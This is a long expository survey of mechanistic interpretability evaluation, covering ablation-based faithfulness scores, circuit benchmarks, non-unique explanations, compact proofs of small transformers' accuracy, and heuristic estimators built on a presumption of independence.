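The hypothesis had three claims. The first was that only three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The second claim was that the first two heads get their information from the string's first symbol and from an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses. The third concerned how the remaining head uses the nesting depth at each position.

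The first and second claims recovered 88 per cent of performance, the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, and a single run testing all three claims combined up to 51 inputs. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but wrong in some details. In a second test, the usual simple account of induction heads recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer language model. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent by adding pathways to the account, so the test also helped them improve the hypothesis.

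A score such as 72 per cent is harder to interpret. It could come from an explanation that is right except for many small omissions, or from one that misses something essential. A member of the team later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers, and that a score of about 95 per cent would have been more reassuring. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of disappointing scores.

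### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The same circuit can score very differently under different tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect object circuit. The original 87 per cent came from applying mean ablation to whole heads at particular word positions. When they ablated individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Some other combinations of test settings gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely around the average, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of per cent.

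Part of the problem is that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true computation was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries no useful information except each character's position. The third character is third in every string, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

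Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, dealt with this by fixing the conditions. They supplied four tasks, a standard replacement input for every prompt, and a hidden test set. Their faithfulness score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under the curve rewards methods that find components which help the model do the task. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model's own behaviour, so zero is best, and a good circuit has to include harmful components too.

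By the second measure, circuit-finding methods clearly work. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, while a method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of ablating each connection scored 0.03. On difficult school science questions, the best score for the larger Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark.

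A good score on this measure may not mean that a method finds the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The best method did so 81 per cent of the time. Ablating each connection in turn, which scored best on GPT-2 small, did so 28 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random ranking. The researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. The method also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several are removed together.

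Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits also better reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Among circuits from four automated methods, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. In a separate experiment, they made variants of a published circuit for comparing years by swapping some of its connections for others. The error rate among these variants also depended on the choice of ablation, rising from 4.4 per cent with resampling to 53.4 per cent with zero ablation.

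Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the unusual signals a circuit receives when everything around it is replaced. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent errors reversed. However, their measure of behaviour on new prompts is also an ablation test, with resampling. The experiments therefore mainly show that two reasonable tests often give different results, although some of the lower-quality circuits also scored higher on faithfulness than a known correct one.

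### Several explanations that pass the same test

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

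They first ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations and with the gates feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

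They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and accepted a match only if changing a step and changing the corresponding neurons always had the same effect on the answer. By this standard, the network contained both algorithms, each in several places, with 159 perfect matches for these two alone.

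As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Such simple tasks put few constraints on an explanation, so the counts do not carry over to language models. Some differences between interpretations are also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations at different levels of detail will naturally differ. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such differences by holding the level of detail fixed, so that their explanations do conflict.

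A version of the problem also appears in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit favoured the right name on every test sentence when all connections outside it were set to zero. The researchers then found 20 such circuits. One had only three connections, and the researchers could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

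Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all part of its normal operation. But their results may have another explanation. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. Yet the model still had all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either those 96 are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. A search that optimises performance in a mostly inactive network could find computations that the intact model does not rely on.

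### Whether prediction needs a unique explanation

One reply is that uniqueness matters little if an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. The reply suits heuristic explanations because their purpose is to estimate an average. All 85 perfect XOR circuits give the same answers on the tested inputs, so any of them can be used to predict the network's accuracy on those inputs.

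It works less well for predicting what happens after a change. In the model with two redundant chains, one researcher might report the first chain and another the second. Both would correctly predict the model's normal behaviour but wrongly expect the model to fail if the chain they had found were removed. Explanations that agree on every tested input can also disagree on untested ones.

That last difficulty affects every test in this section, because each one runs the network on a sample of inputs. Suppose a component has the same activation on all inputs except one in a million, where it causes a harmful output. A test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss that input. Resampling would then replace the component's activation with an identical value, and the score would be the same whether or not the hypothesis mentioned the component. This is realistic, since Barez and colleagues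 note that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases.

Some researchers have begun to extend these tests beyond the sample. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that uses formal verification to guarantee a circuit's faithfulness under small changes to an input. The guarantee covers inputs close to ones researchers already have, but not a rare input unlike any of them. The component's weights still determine its response to such an input, so a researcher could in principle deduce that response without ever finding the input.

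## Proofs built from explanations, and why they weaken as models grow

A proof about a network's accuracy covers every possible input, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They worked out how some very small transformers solve a simple task, then used that explanation to prove that the transformers are accurate.

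### Proof length and tightness

The transformers receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

Each theorem states that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short and applies to every network, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They did not count the time they had spent studying the network. They also measured tightness, the ratio of b to the true accuracy. They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151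 networks.

The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. The shortest proof takes no computation and establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero. Between these, someone who understands nothing about the network can run it on half the sequences and count the rest as failures, which proves that the accuracy is at least about 50 per cent. An explanation is useful if it allows a better guarantee for the same amount of computation.

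### Shortening the proof

The networks all solve the task in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the output. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, so in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 23 nearly all of it goes to 40. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about seven, which are rarely the largest of four. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

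The researchers' *cubic proof* needs only part of this explanation. The head's output is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, each number's weight depends on the number, its position and the last number in the sequence. Whether a wrong answer outscores the right one therefore depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number.

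Suppose the network got 12, 40, 7, 23 wrong. Either 12 or 7 must push it toward the wrong answer at least as strongly as the other. If 12 does, replacing 7 with a second 12 cannot correct the error, and the same reasoning applies if it is 7. So if the network is right when 12 appears twice and when 7 appears twice, it must also be right on the original sequence. Position has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

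The program therefore has to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of combinations is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the program can reuse many intermediate results. The proof then takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. Brute force could check only about four sequences with the same number of operations.

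The cubic proof saves more computation over brute force when sequences are longer. For networks trained to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

### What happens to an unexplained part

A proof can deal with an unexplained part by checking it on every input it might receive, or by assuming it does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call the second option *pessimal ablation*, which replaces the part's activation with the value that lowers accuracy most.

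The cubic proof uses both options. It calculates in full how strongly each of the 64 numbers, once attended to, raises the score of each possible answer, and it assumes the worst about order. Shorter proofs replace more of the checking with worst cases. For example, they treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. This weakens the guarantee only slightly when the head barely attends to those numbers, but the proof has to count a sequence as a failure if another number comes too close to the largest. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this excluded about 7 per cent of sequences. The main proof of this type takes about two million operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof, but guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

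Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation gave weaker guarantees. A shorter proof replaces more of the network with a simplified description, and the proof has to allow for any errors in that description. Among proofs of the same type, however, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Judging an explanation by its proof therefore requires considering both the proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee.

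The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying. They knew that the head copies numbers but not how its matrices do so, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full to check that it copies.

### How worst-case errors build up

Suppose the right answer leads the next-best one by 3 points, and 100 unexplained components each add or subtract 0.1 from that lead. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel. Their total is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, and it erases the lead in roughly one case in a thousand. But someone who can prove only the size of each error has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead, by a total of 10, so they can't guarantee the answer. With 10,000 such components, the typical error would be 10 and the worst case 1,000.

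Errors may also cancel for a reason the proof leaves out. If one component adds 5 whenever another subtracts 5, and vice versa, their sum is always zero, but taking the worst case for each separately gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the predictable part of one component's contribution into the other before calculating the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent guarantee fell to 34.9 per cent.

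The problem is worse when errors multiply. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, including the preference for larger numbers, the remainders looked like noise. They then tried to limit how much the product of these remainders could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores. For the network they studied most closely, the methods gave very different limits:

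| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact answer) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst once | 5.67 |
| Limit how far each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

On this scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the true effect is harmless. An effect as large as the limit of 97 could hide the difference between numbers up to 13 apart. A limit of 2,732 is useless because it is larger than the whole range of scores. Assuming the worst at every multiplication instead of once reduced the average guarantee across all the networks from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent.

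In a network this small, one can simply multiply the matrices. On his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Gross why this wouldn't also work for larger networks (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*). Gross replied that multiplying the matrices is feasible even in large networks, but most networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices. Considering every way these functions could interact takes about as much work as running the network on every input. The alternative is to assume the worst at each step, but the resulting limits become looser as the network gets deeper. A good explanation of the nonlinear part can help. Yip and colleagues used theirs to put an upper limit on the error of the modular-addition MLP without running it on every input.

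### Proving that there is no structure

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the experiments, doesn't expect provable guarantees ever to work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts might interact, even interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In the example with 100 components, the errors cancel because nothing coordinates them. A proof that relied on this would have to show that there is no coordination, and it is often very hard to prove that structure is absent.

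Mathematics has well-known examples. The digits of π appear to be evenly distributed, with 0 making up a tenth of them, but nobody has proved it. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. This is also unproved, and mathematicians have shown that natural generalisations of it are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

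Computer scientists have the same difficulty with cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into strings that look random. They can search for patterns in the output and fail to find any, but proving that none exist is considered out of reach for some of these functions. Physicists similarly struggle to prove from a formal model of a gas's motion that the gas will spread through a room. In all these cases, people can explain what happens by assuming there is no hidden pattern, although they can't prove it.

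The examples make the Alignment Research Center's conclusion plausible, but they don't establish it. Some facts about an absence of structure are easy to check, such as the harmlessness of the leftover noise in the small transformer. It is unclear whether large networks contain too many that are hard to check. Gross and colleagues share the concern. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to accumulate, and suggest that future work might replace worst cases with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center has already made such an estimate for the same kind of network, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

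### The case for seeking guarantees

Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. One remedy is to train the network further to suppress noise that serves no purpose, which leaves less to bound. This would not remove interference from components that are useful elsewhere, so Gross also suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. For example, random vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little, but checking this requires comparing every pair. If researchers chose the vectors by a rule, they could calculate the maximum overlap from the rule.

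Guarantees also matter most when it is least safe to assume there is no structure. Filan noted that treating the entries of a matrix as random is probably a bad idea if someone may have chosen the weights adversarially. In the example with 100 components, training might have produced a network in which all the errors line up on a few rare inputs. An estimate that treats the errors as unrelated would miss this until someone pointed it out, whereas a valid proof already allows for it.

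But the existing proofs provide only limited protection of this kind. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the networks actually fail on about 13,000. If one of those failures were catastrophic, researchers could not tell from the guarantee. Gross pointed out that the proofs divide inputs into cases, so researchers could give dangerous cases more weight or try to prove that no failures occur in them. He acknowledged that the resulting guarantees might be much weaker.

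Gross originally wanted proofs for their own sake, but came to see them mainly as a way to grade explanations. This could be especially useful if AI systems produce the explanations. When an automated system labels a model's neurons, researchers can't easily tell how far to trust the labels. If the system had to produce a proof instead, they could judge its understanding by the proof's length and tightness, which are much harder to game. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a general way to assess whether a mechanistic explanation is accurate and simple.

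### Later proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for such networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both accounts had overlooked, and offered an explanation that combined the two.

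To test the explanation, the researchers wrote a program that builds an idealised network from it, calculates how strongly this network favours each right answer, and limits how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is weaker but still valid if the explanation is wrong. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and ran three times as fast as brute force. The researchers could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The result is good evidence for the new explanation in the networks where the proof succeeded. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the network may work differently from the explanation or the worst-case limits may be too loose.

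In 2025, Gross described a project to generate proofs almost automatically with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would start from the assumption that the crosscoder's features describe the network perfectly, then bound the error one feature at a time. This takes less computation than checking every input if there are fewer features than inputs. The proof would also have to bound the interactions between pairs of features, which would take roughly one run of the network per pair, or about a trillion runs for a crosscoder with a million features.

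No compact proof has yet covered a large language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reviews the work of Gross and colleagues and the verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues, and notes that both approaches apply only to small models because proof and verification techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can explain large models accurately enough.

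## Estimates that assume independence until structure is pointed out

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst that its unexplained parts could do together. A heuristic explanation starts from a milder assumption, which Christiano and colleagues call the *presumption of independence*: two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For any two random quantities X and Y, the average of their product is

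E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related takes the covariance to be zero and estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. Anyone who later works out the covariance can add it back.

### Twin primes

Mathematicians already reason this way about unsolved problems. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but a short argument makes it very plausible. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

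The two events are related, and accounting for the connections improves the estimate. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but 1/3 for x and x + 2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and the factors for larger primes are even closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the original estimate by about 32 per cent. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, no further correction matters when N is large. Numerical evidence supports this, but a proof seems far off.

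Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. It can be off by chance, as when the simple formula predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 and there are four. It can also be wrong because someone may have overlooked a connection. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

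A counting problem in Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) shows how much ignoring structure can change an estimate. In a completed sudoku grid, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the 81 cells, and a random filling satisfies any one of the 27 constraints with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,070. Treating all the constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from the grids in which every box is correct, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives a better estimate of about 15,000.

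Three boxes side by side contain each digit exactly three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns, so six of the 18 constraints are redundant, and dropping them raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Each estimate follows from valid counting and an assumption of independence, and nothing in the calculation shows how far off it is.

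### The estimator and its advice

To make this reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues separated the general rules from the facts about a particular problem. The rules make up the heuristic estimator, G, which takes a formally defined quantity X and arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess, written G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). The arguments, also called advice, contain the facts about X. The estimator needs to accept several arguments at once because no argument is final. One person may find a reason to raise the estimate, and another may find a reason to lower it.

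ARC researchers give an example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no advice, the estimator counts each of the 20 digits as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate G(Y) is 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With all 20 calculations, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78.

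### Means and covariances in a small network

The same kind of correction works inside a network. Let x and y be inputs from the standard normal distribution. Since ReLU sets negative values to zero, the average of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. With no information about how x and y are related, the estimated average of ReLU(x) × ReLU(y) is the product of the two averages, 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Suppose someone then points out that y is always −x. At least one of the factors is then always zero, so the true average is 0. The covariance of ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) is about −0.159, and adding it to the original estimate gives 0.

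*Covariance propagation* extends this to a whole network. At each layer, the method describes the activations by a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix A and adds constants b, the means μ become Aμ + b and the covariances Σ become AΣAᵀ. This step is exact. If the input to a ReLU is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the average output is

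m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The covariance of two ReLU outputs generally has no such simple formula, so a program approximates it numerically. The outputs of a ReLU are no longer normal. The method nevertheless replaces them with a normal distribution that has the same means and covariances, then continues to the next layer.

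This replacement discards information, as a tiny network shows. Its first layer has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output is ReLU(−h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ + h₂ is the absolute value of x, the last neuron's input is never positive, and the output is always 0. The estimate depends on what the method tracks:

| What the method tracks | Mean of −h₁ − h₂ | Variance of −h₁ − h₂ | Estimated average output |
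|---|---|---|---|
| Means and variances only | −0.798 | 0.682 | 0.073 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | −0.798 | 0.363 | 0.026 |
| Exact distribution | −0.798 | 0.363 | 0 |

Including the covariance of −0.159 gives the right variance and removes nearly two-thirds of the error. The remaining error comes from the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with this mean and variance is positive about 9 per cent of the time, whereas −h₁ − h₂ is never positive. Tracking higher-order summaries, called cumulants, can recover some of the lost information about shape.

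Other relationships don't show up in the covariances. For example, one layer might pass on a string of bits together with an extra bit that it computes by scrambling the string. A later layer recomputes the extra bit and checks that the two versions match, which they always do. But the extra bit has almost no covariance with any single bit of the string, so the method treats it as independent of the string and estimates that the check succeeds only half the time.

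In principle, advice could specify which relationships to track. Christiano and colleagues designed an estimator for circuits of logic gates that takes a list of correlations to track as advice and treats everything else as independent by default. Wu notes that a fixed method such as covariance propagation has the choice of what to track built in, so it needs no separate advice.

### Estimating the accuracy of the largest-of-K transformer

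In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the presumption of independence to the type of transformer for which Gross and colleagues had devised proofs of accuracy. His network receives ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 and is trained to output the largest. He estimated its *soft accuracy*, the average probability it gives to the right answer.

Wu's program approximates each distribution by ten numbers: the average of its lowest tenth, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities that it treats as independent, the program calculates all 100 combinations, sorts them, and averages them in groups of ten.

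The program goes through each possible largest number in turn. If the largest is 40, the other nine are all below 40, and the weights determine how the attention score for 40 compares with the scores for smaller numbers. So far the only error comes from grouping values into tenths. But the share of attention that 40 receives depends on all ten scores, so Wu assumes that the other nine scores are independent draws from one distribution.

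Wu makes similar assumptions at later steps. He multiplies each smaller number's share of attention by its effect on the output as if the two were unrelated, although both depend on what the number is. He also treats the main contributions to an answer's score as independent of each other, and does the same for the scores of the 64 possible answers. The program then calculates the probability of the right answer and averages it over all the possible largest numbers. A proof has to assume the worst combination of errors at the corresponding steps, while Wu estimates their typical effect.

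For a thoroughly trained network, the program estimated a soft accuracy of 0.99992 in about three seconds, compared with a true value of 0.99990. This was an easy test, since a guess of exactly 1 would also have been within 0.0001 of the truth. A harder test used 100 copies of the network, each with random noise added to every weight. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. They also became consistently lower when Wu divided the distributions into more than ten parts, so the result depends partly on the number of parts. He was only "somewhat satisfied" with the method. He was less concerned that he had fitted it to the answers, since it had few adjustable settings and he had not used its performance to choose between versions.

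The Alignment Research Center considers these estimates much closer to the truth than the guarantees from proofs. The comparison is only rough, because the proofs concern how often the network's top answer is right, and Wu's network takes ten numbers as input instead of four. A valid guarantee never exceeds the true accuracy, whereas Wu's estimates usually made the damaged networks look better than they were.

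### What a good estimator should do

Wu designed his program for one type of network. A general estimator would have to work for any formally defined quantity, and Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties it should have. It should return the right value for a constant. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms (linearity). If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimator should be able to use the proof and return an estimate of at least zero. Irrelevant arguments should not change its answer, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. Finally, it should treat quantities as independent when no argument connects them.

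Simple estimators fail these modest-sounding requirements. One takes the best proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity and returns their midpoint. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator returns ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the others are 0, so they sum to 1, but the four estimates sum to 2. The more sophisticated estimator for circuits often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

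In their 2024 paper, ARC researchers tried to add another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate, on average, should raise it today. Probability theory expresses this idea in the law of iterated expectations, and the researchers looked for an equivalent for estimators. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set, the estimator should satisfy

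G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, the estimate is 90.5 when the estimator has only the digit for √101. Learning the digit for √102 could raise or lower the estimate, but the best guess of the new estimate is still 90.5.

A program could satisfy this version of the requirement by the trick of recognising when the quantity to estimate is one of its own outputs and returning whatever value satisfies the equation. The equation is also little help in designing an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator estimating its own output.

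The researchers therefore tried a more concrete version, which they called *accuracy*. Instead of asking the estimator to predict its own errors, they averaged the actual errors over a family of problems D:

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0, for Y from D.

Here X is a predictor, a quantity that could help estimate Y. The condition ensures that adding a multiple of X to the estimate cannot reduce its typical error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it fails the condition when X is c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate removes this error.

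With several predictors, linear regression finds the weighted sum that satisfies the condition for all of them. The researchers used two mathematical problems to test whether an estimator could combine arguments in this way.

One was to estimate the average product of many normal variables with mean zero, given their covariances. For four variables, the answer is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

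where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are more than 650 million terms, so an argument might supply the sum of only some of them. Certain very large groups of terms have sums that are easy to calculate.

To combine two such sums, the estimator has to weight them, and the correct weights depend on how many terms the sums share. The researchers proved that finding these weights can be as hard as 3SAT, a logic problem that most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve. A program could estimate the overlap from a random sample of terms, but it might need an exponentially large sample to get usable weights. The researchers did not rule out a better way to combine the sums, but they suspect that no method is both fast and accurate.

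Their other test problem was estimating the *permanent* of a matrix. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. For the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), the permanent is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Calculating the permanent is infeasible for large matrices, but there are simple estimates that assume different kinds of independence. For this matrix, the estimates based on row totals and on column totals both give 9, and one based on the total of all the entries gives 10.125.

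Linear regression over random matrices combines the three estimates by adding multiples of the row and column estimates and subtracting a multiple of the third. The result can be negative even when every entry of the matrix is positive, although the permanent of such a matrix is always positive. It is more natural to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third, which gives 9 × 9 / 10.125 = 8, the exact answer in this case. This formula never gives a negative result for a matrix of positive entries, but it does not satisfy the accuracy condition over any natural family of matrices.

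The researchers concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to express the idea, because it could require calculations that are probably infeasible and it ruled out an estimate that seemed reasonable. They left open how to formalise the principle that errors should be unpredictable. By then they had shifted most of their effort to describing a network's activations, as covariance propagation does.

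### How true arguments can mislead

Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate after receiving a true fact. The square-root example shows how someone could exploit this. The true sum of the 20 digits is 78, and the estimate with no advice is 90. If someone truthfully reveals only the nine digits that are 5 or higher, the estimate rises to 109.5, and if they reveal only the other 11, it falls to 58.5, even though the estimator handles each digit correctly.

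Someone explaining a network could mislead an estimator by choosing which components to mention, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small but not the negative name movers. An automated search for arguments would also produce misleading ones if it were rewarded for reaching a particular answer. Wu warns in his thesis that carefully selected arguments might lead an estimator to any conclusion.

As a safeguard, Christiano and colleagues propose looking for an argument so complete that further arguments barely change the estimate, even if an adversary chooses them. The calculation of all 20 digits meets this standard. The twin prime argument probably does too, once it includes the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and so on, because a further large correction would be a major discovery in number theory. If an estimator's answer did change substantially, a bad argument would be the more likely cause. It is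 much harder to know when the search for structure in a neural network is complete. The Alignment Research Center hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly, without ruling out every possible structure as a proof would.

### The no-coincidence principle

A thorough search for structure is useful only if there is some to find, so the Alignment Research Center's programme relies on the *no-coincidence principle*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2019 that when "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. The principle does not apply to unremarkable facts. For example, the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but this needs no explanation because about half of all random digit sequences would too.

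Prime numbers are a more surprising case. Apart from 2, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Among the first n primes, those that leave 1 are ahead for only one value of n up to 10,000, though one might expect each type to be ahead about half the time. A random process would be this lopsided about 1 per cent of the time, and mathematicians have found a heuristic explanation for the imbalance. A trained neural network is a much more extreme case, because a random function would almost never do its task so well. If the principle holds, there is a reason for the network's success that someone could in theory give to an estimator.

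As informal evidence, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures, but cautioned against taking the figure too seriously. Mathematicians also tend to propose conjectures they have some reason to believe, so the list is probably biased towards the principle.

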